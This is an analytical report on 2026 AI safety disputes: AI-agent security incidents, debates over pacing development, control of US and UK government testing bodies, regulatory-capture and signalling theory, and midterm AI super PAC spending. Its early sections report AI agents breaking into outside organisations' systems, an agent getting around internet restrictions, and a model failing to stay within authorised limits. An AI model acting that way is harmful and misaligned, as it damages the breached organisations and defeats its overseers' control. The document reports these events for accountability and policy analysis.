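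Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties before it had the full facts, and that it had reported a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. By the hearing, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was reviewing tests dating back to November 2025 and said the review cost more than $500,000 a day. Albanese had described the company as constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

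Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems elsewhere. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's assurances about Australia rest on the companies' own searches. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such incidents. They also wanted Australia to change its copyright rules in their favour, which gave them a reason to be on good terms with the committee.

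A reporting law would matter because voluntary disclosure had already failed more than once. In early September, Fortune (2026) covered another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and noted that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such events. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the wiki but would not say when.

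### Inquiries in the United States

Two American inquiries could obtain records that the METR and Redwood investigators never saw. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened one into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has a broader inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incident can't have been the original reason for it.

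The most useful records would be from late May to early July. Messages between the team that first saw the agents communicating and the people responsible for security could show whether a warning got lost or someone decided to carry on despite it. Either would be consistent with OpenAI's published account, but the second would be much more serious. For the Australian case, the equivalent would be records of internal discussions between 11 August and 10 September.

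### The argument over pace

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and wrote that companies might need to pace the growth of their models' capabilities so that safeguards could keep up. One of the outside investigators argued in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the warning "might be the last one we get".

On 12 September, Dario Amodei took up the theme in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting outside evaluators. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

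Meta and Nvidia disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example reasonably supports letting each company decide, since it knows best when its own product isn't ready. But OpenAI also knew its own systems best, and still restarted its tests in July without understanding the warning signs.

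The incidents don't settle whether slowing down is the right remedy. OpenAI's evidence suggests that monitoring it already had, or would soon have, could have caught the agents in time. If so, the obvious lesson is to use that monitoring during tests, which doesn't require building less capable models. Supporters of a slower pace can answer that OpenAI missed two months of warnings, and that staff need time to understand new behaviour before the next model arrives. OpenAI also expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. That gives defenders a reason to want more time, but it also means that a pause by two companies would give them little of it.

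President Trump rejected new guardrails in mid-September, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he instead obtained a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. These commitments concern how a company supervises itself, which may be why companies that disagreed about the pace of AI development could all sign. How much an auditor can find out will depend on the terms of access, and under the terms OpenAI set for METR and Redwood, an auditor could not have examined what happened in May.

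### Whether the leaders gain from a slowdown

Critics object that a slowdown suits the leading companies. If all companies slow down together, their ranking stays roughly the same and the leaders can spend less on competing. Agreements between rivals to restrict output are normally suspect under competition law for similar reasons. The objection applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. The two companies' opponents also had interests, since Nvidia sells the chips used for training and a general slowdown would make it harder for Meta to catch up.

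The leading companies can reply that they had already slowed down at their own expense. In August, OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It said this had caused "significant cost and delays". Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

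These losses make it harder to dismiss the safety concerns as talk, since a company rarely gives up a product launch for show. But they are weaker evidence that everyone should slow down. OpenAI paused after its agents broke into other organisations, when continuing would have risked further breaches and legal trouble. A company that has to pause for its own reasons also benefits if its rivals pause too.

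Who would gain from a proposal depends largely on its details. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic while smaller companies caught up. An agreement that let the leading companies set the pace for everyone would protect their position, and so would a long approval process.

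## The struggle over government testing bodies

CAISI and UK AISI could settle some of these disputes, since both can test models before release and neither has a model to sell. That gave officials and companies a reason to care who controlled the two bodies. In 2026, White House officials reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments and asked American developers to delay giving UK AISI access to new models. They also wrote a framework for testing models and kept it secret.

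### CAISI under three names

In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing the word "safety". NIST's web page for the renamed centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the mission he gave it almost word for word. Its staff are to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, test for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and chemical weapons, and assess rival countries' models. They must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This last task fits badly with testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous could give a foreign regulator a reason to restrict it.

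The centre lost two directors in 2026. Much of what the public knows about that year comes from people who spoke anonymously to the Wall Street Journal (in a story that the Hindustan Times republished), the Associated Press and the news site Transformer. The table separates their accounts from what is better established.

| When in 2026 | What is established | What unnamed sources added |
|---|---|---|
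| April | Collin Burns, the new director, was out within days | Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer |
| May | An announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website | White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order |
| June | The order told the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified testing process | Officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the order took effect |
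| July | CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models | CAISI was still testing frontier models internally |
| By November | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned, and CAISI had become CAISSI | Staff now answered informally to a White House office |

Burns held the post for four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It was reasonable to object to his appointment, because he would have overseen tests of his former employer while it was suing the government. But the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI, so having worked for a developer did not rule someone out of a senior post at the centre.

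The June order created a rival to CAISI. According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the order made the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency responsible for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. Some officials complained that CAISI was already doing this work. The unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times said these officials saw the publishing halt as a sign that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted more say over model testing.

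Like the president's opponents, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to secrecy. In a letter on 26 June, he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe models.

The halt was partial. CAISI published two assessments in July, both of Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In late 2024, under its original name, the centre had published joint tests with UK AISI of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. If it now publishes only on foreign models, the public would get a one-sided picture even if every report were accurate. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In late November NIST's page for the centre still featured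 the July assessment of GLM-5.2 under its news.

Fall resigned after a few months as director. As of November, the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, was filling in.

### Influence and independence

The Associated Press reported the informal link to the White House on 8 November, citing two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Because the arrangement is informal, there may be no written order confirming it or showing what it requires.

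Critics fear that White House officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also press for harsh findings about a company they dislike, a realistic worry after the administration's fights with Anthropic. In October, President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has reported that CAISSI answers to this group, but people who took sides in earlier disputes now have a large role in AI policy.

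The Associated Press gave no example of an altered finding. It also described a more favourable view, that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Fable 5 ban lends this view some support. According to Transformer, Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but their tests appear to have had little effect on the decision. Senior White House and cabinet officials made that decision among themselves, with several business leaders. A testing centre with direct access to those officials might have led them to ask what Amazon's bypass unlocked.

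More influence would not make up for CAISSI's public silence. If it privately persuades the president's staff that a model is safe, the decision may improve, but outsiders still can't tell whether the advice was sound or whether anyone followed it.

Security officials have legitimate reasons to withhold some results. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same, and a list of the government systems a model can break into would be even more useful to an attacker. But these reasons don't apply equally to every result. UK AISI published how often Mythos Preview completed its simulated network attack but did not publish a method that anyone could copy.

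Money also limits the centre. Transformer estimates that UK AISI's budget is almost six times as large, counting the centre's regular $10 million a year and half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. Without the loan, the ratio is about eight. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times the staff. The developers' own documents suggest that this difference in resources matters. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

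### Why developers defended their tester

In June, OpenAI published a policy blueprint asking the government to give more resources and responsibilities to CAISI, which looks for faults in the company's products. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies. The unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times said OpenAI was among several companies that made the case for CAISI to administration officials.

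The likely alternative, testing by an intelligence agency, explains much of this. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. Analysts told the newspaper that companies might have to change their release plans if they feared national security officials would judge a model too risky. A developer would understandably prefer civilian specialists who know its models to an intelligence agency that may not explain its objections. A favourable government test can also help a company win customers' trust, especially if the testers are competent.

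OpenAI's argument still has merit. The centre has skilled staff and little money, and the public benefits from better tests whatever OpenAI's motives are. But a developer risks little by supporting a tester that cannot compel access. Support for a duty to hand over models, or to publish unfavourable results, would be better evidence of its commitment to outside scrutiny.

David Sacks disagreed with both camps. He and other White House AI advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whichever agency ran it. This concern is fair for any system that makes companies wait, but much less so for publishing the results of completed tests.

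### The framework nobody outside can read

The June order also asked companies to give the government voluntary access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents.

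Reports differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites unnamed people who said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) relays a Politico story that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. The reports could both be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version. According to Politico, the companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference during development, and the White House agreed. If Politico's account is correct, three of the companies under review helped shape rules that the public cannot read.

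Officials told companies that the government would review only closed models, according to three unnamed people cited in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Testing before release is especially valuable for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them, though one argument for the limit is that anyone can test these models after release.

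AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only the participating companies can see the framework. A smaller developer that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the document. The document was still secret on 10 September and does not appear to have been released since.

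When tests stay unpublished, the public has to rely on people with a stake in the result. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review and that the process was "productive", but the public doesn't know what the reviewers tested or found. Likewise, the only public account of CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards comes from Anthropic. Both accounts may be honest, but each company was selling the model it described.

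Secrecy also makes it harder for the government to defend itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that people can attribute an approval to cronyism, or a ban such as the one on Fable 5 to bias against its developer. The article accepts that officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker. It argues that they could still publish the criteria for a review and the definition of a covered model, so outside researchers could judge the quality of the tests.

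### Britain waits for American models

UK AISI depends on American companies for most of the models it wants to test. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its tests before a release. Anthropic's explanation that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" describes the restriction but gives no reason for it.

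A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. Politico cited an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request reportedly came from Cairncross's office, which had also been behind the order to stop publishing.

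The American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This is a coherent reason for going first, because a model that finds software flaws will find them in American government systems too, and each additional organisation with access adds some risk of a leak. But if the American review takes the full 30 days before a release, British testers can start only when the public does, and the developer can't fix the problems they find before release.

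Anthropic appears to have complied, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The government had banned Anthropic from giving two models to foreigners less than three months earlier, so the company may also have had its own reasons for caution. OpenAI declined to comment. It had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, but it had also submitted Astra to the American review, so it may have followed the White House's preferred order of testing. The reports do not name any model that OpenAI withheld.

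In a September letter to Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, sent before Politico's story, UK AISI director Henry de Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also quotes the letter. De Zoete said the institute still tested some of the world's most capable models before release, including Astra, and that its "trusted relationships" let it cover models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence of the institute's overall coverage, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know about Mythos 5.1. Members of Parliament also did not learn from the letter that Washington had asked for the delay.

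Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter of 7 September that a request for a meeting with UK AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The British government also chooses when to talk about the institute's tests. In January, a minister declined to say whether the institute had received the latest models from four American developers, saying the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, when the press asked about Mythos 5.1, a government spokesperson volunteered that the institute had just tested Astra.

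### How air crash investigators protect their independence

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, reasoning that investigators who may have to criticise a department can't properly work inside it. The board has five members with fixed five-year terms, and at most three may belong to one party. By law, the president can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so that Congress sees what the board asked for.

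The board can also subpoena evidence from companies, and it must make its reports public. Aircraft makers supply engineers to help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but these engineers don't take part in deciding the cause. When material is sensitive, the board withholds only part of it. For instance, it releases relevant parts of the transcript of a cockpit recording, but not the audio.

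CAISI has none of these protections. The White House removed one of its directors within days, companies can refuse to give it a model, and no law requires it to publish. The comparison is imperfect because crash investigators start work after a disaster, whereas CAISI often handles products that are still trade secrets. Trade secrecy is a better reason for silence before a product's release than after it. Written rules can also fail to prevent a removal. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, who challenged his removal in court.

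A testing body can publish regularly while staying within a government department. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public, according to the Associated Press.

Congress has considered strengthening the AI centre. In July, Transformer described a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the centre's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

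## What each side gains from a safety dispute

Everyone who took a public position in the seven disputes had something to gain or lose by it. The table shows how each dispute stood in early December 2026.

| Dispute | Main claims, by whom and of what kind | At stake | Means used | Public evidence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's warnings | Anthropic: its models can hack (capability). Sacks: it spreads fear to shape the rules (conduct) | State AI laws, Anthropic's reputation | Essays, posts, lobbying | Text of SB 53, UK AISI's tests; no logs of the espionage campaign | SB 53 became law; Sacks conceded the hacking danger but not the rest |
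| DeepSeek | CAISI: weaker and easier to misuse (capability, safeguard). Anthropic: copied Claude (conduct) | Sales of Chinese models, chip export controls | Government evaluation, public accusation | Downloadable models, public benchmarks; no account records | No ruling on copying; mixed results for later Chinese models |
| Grok | xAI and X: the problem is fixed (safeguard) | Fines, access to national markets | Blocking, investigations, lawsuits | The images, outsiders' tests | Partial fixes; Canada found a violation; British and EU cases open |
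| Pentagon blacklisting | Anthropic: Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons (capability). Pentagon: Anthropic might sabotage it (conduct) | Defence contracts, billions in other revenue | Supply-chain risk designation, lawsuits | Court records; no reliability tests | One designation set aside, one upheld; appeals open |
| Fable 5 | US officials: its protections failed. Anthropic: only narrowly (safeguard) | Worldwide sales of two models | Export controls | Anthropic's tests, one outside review; not Amazon's report | Ban lifted after 18 days, with a new classifier |
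| OpenAI's agents | OpenAI: what it knew and when (conduct), and that better monitoring would have caught them (safeguard) | Legal liability, the pace of AI development | Disclosures, hearings, inquiries | OpenAI's reports, a limited outside review | Apology to Australia, training pauses; US inquiries open |
| Testing bodies | Unnamed sources: the White House silenced CAISI and delayed British tests (conduct) | Control of test results | Executive order, secret framework, private requests | Mostly anonymous accounts | Framework still secret; CAISSI informally under a White House office |

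The US government imposed its two most drastic measures, the designation and the export ban, before outsiders could examine its evidence. Once such a measure is in force, officials have what they wanted and little reason to publish that evidence. The company is losing money because of the measure and wants to publish whatever helps its case, so the public may hear much more of the company's side.

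### Developers, officials and their allies

Developers want customers and investors to think their models are powerful, and they want governments and cautious buyers to think the same models are safe. They can also gain if rivals' models look unsafe. These aims conflict. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview made the model look formidable, but they also gave officials grounds to treat a bypass of Fable 5 as an emergency. To defend Fable 5, Anthropic had to argue that its small, cheap Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, which gives customers less reason to pay for the more expensive model. A developer that attacks a rival's safety record also gives lawmakers a reason to regulate both companies.

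Developers also need to stay on good terms with officials whose decisions they want to change. In June 2026 Sam Altman wrote that the president's order on testing "gets the balance right". *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in the same week OpenAI was preparing to press the president to move the evaluations from the National Security Agency to CAISI. OpenAI also wanted to know how capable a model had to be before the agency would examine it. Altman may have sincerely liked most of the order, but his praise gave little indication of the changes OpenAI wanted.

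Officials may want control or bargaining power. The Pentagon sought control when it demanded access to Claude for all lawful uses, and Hegseth gained bargaining power by tying the threat of a designation to a contract deadline. Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to claim credit for American dominance. Officials also want to avoid blame. If an official allows a model that criminals then use in a major attack, the public will ask why, while blocking a harmless model usually does the official less harm. The same motive can lead a government to play down a danger, as Australia's may have done in the Medicare case.

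The Trump administration had reasons to stress the danger of particular models and to play down the danger of AI in general. In late September, NPR's *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, by Pfeiffer and Huo, reported that the president thought artificial intelligence had a branding problem and had renamed it "super intelligence". He was promising the public prosperity from the technology and wanted to stay ahead of China. NPR disclosed at the end of the report that Anthropic gives it money.

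Many other participants had commercial interests too. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz profit when the companies they fund can release products quickly. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, so it can lose from either a ban on Claude or a scandal involving it. Security vendors may want access to the strongest models, or may want customers to believe those models are unnecessary. Campaign groups raise more money when their supporters are alarmed. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, attributed a surge in its donations to a backlash against the industry's political spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

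### Who benefits from the rules

The accusation of regulatory capture comes from George Stigler's economic theory that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, set out in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or help fix prices. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and money. A few firms can defeat a much larger public because each firm has a lot at stake, while most citizens have too little at stake to study the question. In one of Stigler's examples, American states in the 1930s tended to set higher weight limits for trucks where farmers used many of them and where railway journeys were too long for trucks to compete.

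SB 53 fits this theory poorly. It has no approval stage that could keep out a newcomer, and its heavier duties fall on the largest companies. The White House's secret testing framework fits better, since three leading developers reportedly helped shape rules that smaller companies could not read. But the framework is voluntary, so it doesn't keep anyone out of the market either.

Stigler's theory also applies to companies that want fewer rules. Many AI companies would benefit from a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and only Congress can pass one.

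*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the Federal Trade Commission economist Bruce Yandle, explains why regulation often has two very different groups of supporters. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without competition from legal sellers. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' argument in public, so the bootleggers profited without having to argue for the laws themselves.

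Export controls on advanced chips have similar support. Some supporters fear what authoritarian governments would do with powerful AI, and American developers gain if their Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Anthropic belongs to both groups. In July 2026, it called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so that democracies' technology would not "advance authoritarian AI" (Anthropic, 2026).

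When a company has both a moral and a commercial motive, the details of the rules it wants can help to separate the two. A company interested only in profit would ask for rules that burden its competitors. Anthropic asked for chip controls, which burden its Chinese rivals, but in the same statement it also asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a government power to block dangerous models, all of which would apply to Anthropic as well. A critic can answer that a rich company can meet these requirements more easily than a new one.

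Yandle's theory applies just as well to Anthropic's opponents. Nvidia sells the chips that the controls restrict, and venture capitalists profit from fast deployment. They have allies who sincerely believe that heavy regulation would delay medical discoveries or let China take the lead.

### What words and silence reveal

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) examines how much a listener can learn from a speaker with different interests when the speaker's statements take no effort or money to make and the listener can't verify them. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

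Their best-known example can be put in terms of AI risk. A developer knows the true level of danger, m, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A lawmaker doesn't know m, and wants to choose rules whose strictness, y, equals it. The developer would prefer slightly stricter rules, y = m + b, where b measures its bias. If the lawmaker believed exact figures, the developer would always add b to the true one, so the lawmaker can't take exact figures at face value. The developer can still communicate in broad categories. The largest possible number of categories, N, is the largest whole number for which

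2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With a bias of 0.1, at most two categories are possible, divided at ½ − 2b, or 0.3. The developer reports "low" danger below that point and "high" danger above it, and the lawmaker sets rules at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 would like rules of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by switching reports. But "high" covers 70% of the possibilities, from moderate danger to catastrophe. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the lawmaker learns nothing from the developer's reports.

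Jack Clark's statement that he was "deeply afraid" is close to what game theorists call cheap talk, because he risked little by saying it and nobody could check it. If Anthropic wants somewhat stricter rules than lawmakers do, lawmakers can infer from the statement that he doesn't think the danger is low, but not much more. This would be true even if Clark were sincere, because an executive who was exaggerating could have used the same words. The theory doesn't apply to Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could hack, which UK AISI could test, or to Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which put a large contract at risk.

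A company can also say nothing. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that silence can be informative if companies can withhold the truth but can't get away with lying.

Suppose five developers have each run the same safety test. Their models blocked 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of attacks. The public knows the five scores but not which developer got which. It assumes each silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones.

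| Step | Scores of the silent developers | What the public assumes about each | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | The developers with 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | The developer with 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | The developer with 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Eventually every developer except the worst publishes, even though no law requires it, and the public correctly takes the worst developer's silence as bad news.

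This depends on the public knowing that every developer has a result. Suppose five more developers have never run the test and would also average 60 if they did. If the public can't tell them apart from the developers that scored 20 and 40, it will expect the seven silent companies to average (5 × 60 + 20 + 40) ÷ 7, or about 51. The two weak developers then do better by staying silent, and the public greatly overestimates the one that blocked only 20% of attacks. Readers of system cards often don't know whether a silent developer has run the test.

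Legitimate secrecy has a similar effect. In the first example with five developers, a government customer might forbid the one with 80 to publish. If the public knows that one of the five is bound to secrecy but not which, the developers with 20 and 40 can also stay silent. The public then assumes the average, about 47, for all three, which underrates the developer with 80 and overrates the other two.

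The theory fails badly for OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal. The Australians couldn't infer anything from the company's month of silence, because they didn't know there was anything to report. The theory works better for Grok. X must have known which countries its block on illegal images covered, and it is hard to think of a good reason for keeping the list secret, so people could reasonably hold its silence against it. Anthropic's refusal to publish technical traces of the espionage campaign is harder to interpret, because the company had a legitimate reason for at least some of that secrecy.

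### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

If Stigler was right, an industry facing new rules will spend money on politicians. In the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, most of the AI money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The networks disagree about AI rules, and each has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

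The table's figures come from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, mainly its Citation Needed pages *Leading the Future* (as of late November) and *Public First* (as of late October). "Spent on races" means independent expenditures, such as advertisements for or against a candidate.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light regulation, and one national framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards and oversight |
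| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Linked nonprofit, which need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Main named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic staff, about $3.2 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei |
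| Raised by the super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million, probably incomplete |
| Spent on races | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Official filings show that few people paid for Leading the Future. It raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $25.2 million in receipts for January to March. Of this, $25 million was a single contribution from Andreessen Horowitz's management company, attributed equally to the firm's two founders, and the rest was bank interest. The committee gave $10 million to other political committees and ended March with $51.1 million in cash.

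Public First's money is harder to trace because much of it passed through the nonprofit. Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in a single quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money would explain most of the gap between what the tracker shows the network raising and spending. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, but the public doesn't know who most of the other donors were.

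Anthropic donated $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, and says that neither gift can be used to influence an election. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company revealed this restriction only when asked whether the first gift complied with laws that bar government contractors from making political contributions. By then, many news outlets had assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer argues that this assumption probably helped Public First by making it look like a match for its richer opponent.

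The restriction also has less effect than it might seem. Under the usual interpretation of the tax rules, such a nonprofit must keep political activity below half of its spending. If Anthropic's $40 million pays for public education, Public First Action can spend almost $40 million more of other donors' money on elections without breaking that limit, provided it has raised that much. Educational advertisements can also resemble campaign ones. One told voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to urge him to support AI safeguards.

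Leading the Future has its own transparency problems. Its nonprofit has undisclosed donors. It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Spending totals depend on what is counted. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. FEC filings up to 20 October, which UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites from CNBC, show about $34 million in direct election spending by Leading the Future and $39 million by groups that want stronger safeguards. Supporters of regulation were therefore not outspent on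 candidates, though their opponents had raised more from named donors.

Smaller groups also spent money on both sides. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to counter the industry's spending, spent more than $1 million against two congressional candidates, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Meta funded its own committees, which focused on state politics. One spent more than $1.2 million on state races in Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

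#### What the advertisements said and what the money bought

Voters heard less about AI safety than one might expect from these sums. Political Bytes (2026), an unsigned news summary, reported in February that both networks' advertisements rarely mentioned AI and were mostly about subjects such as immigration and health care. A group that opposes a candidate over AI rules may do better by attacking the candidate on something voters care about more. The advertisements are therefore poor evidence of what the public thinks about any particular safety claim.

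Almost all the attention went to the congressional primary of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him. Bores lost, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown that opposing the industry could make a race expensive, but it had not gotten a clear opponent of regulation elected.

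Leading the Future's win count in November can overstate what it gained. By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. It spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, and she lost a seat her party had expected to hold. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

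In these cases, money does not seem to have reliably bought agreement, though it may have bought access, which is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the group's allies can block a bill without a majority.

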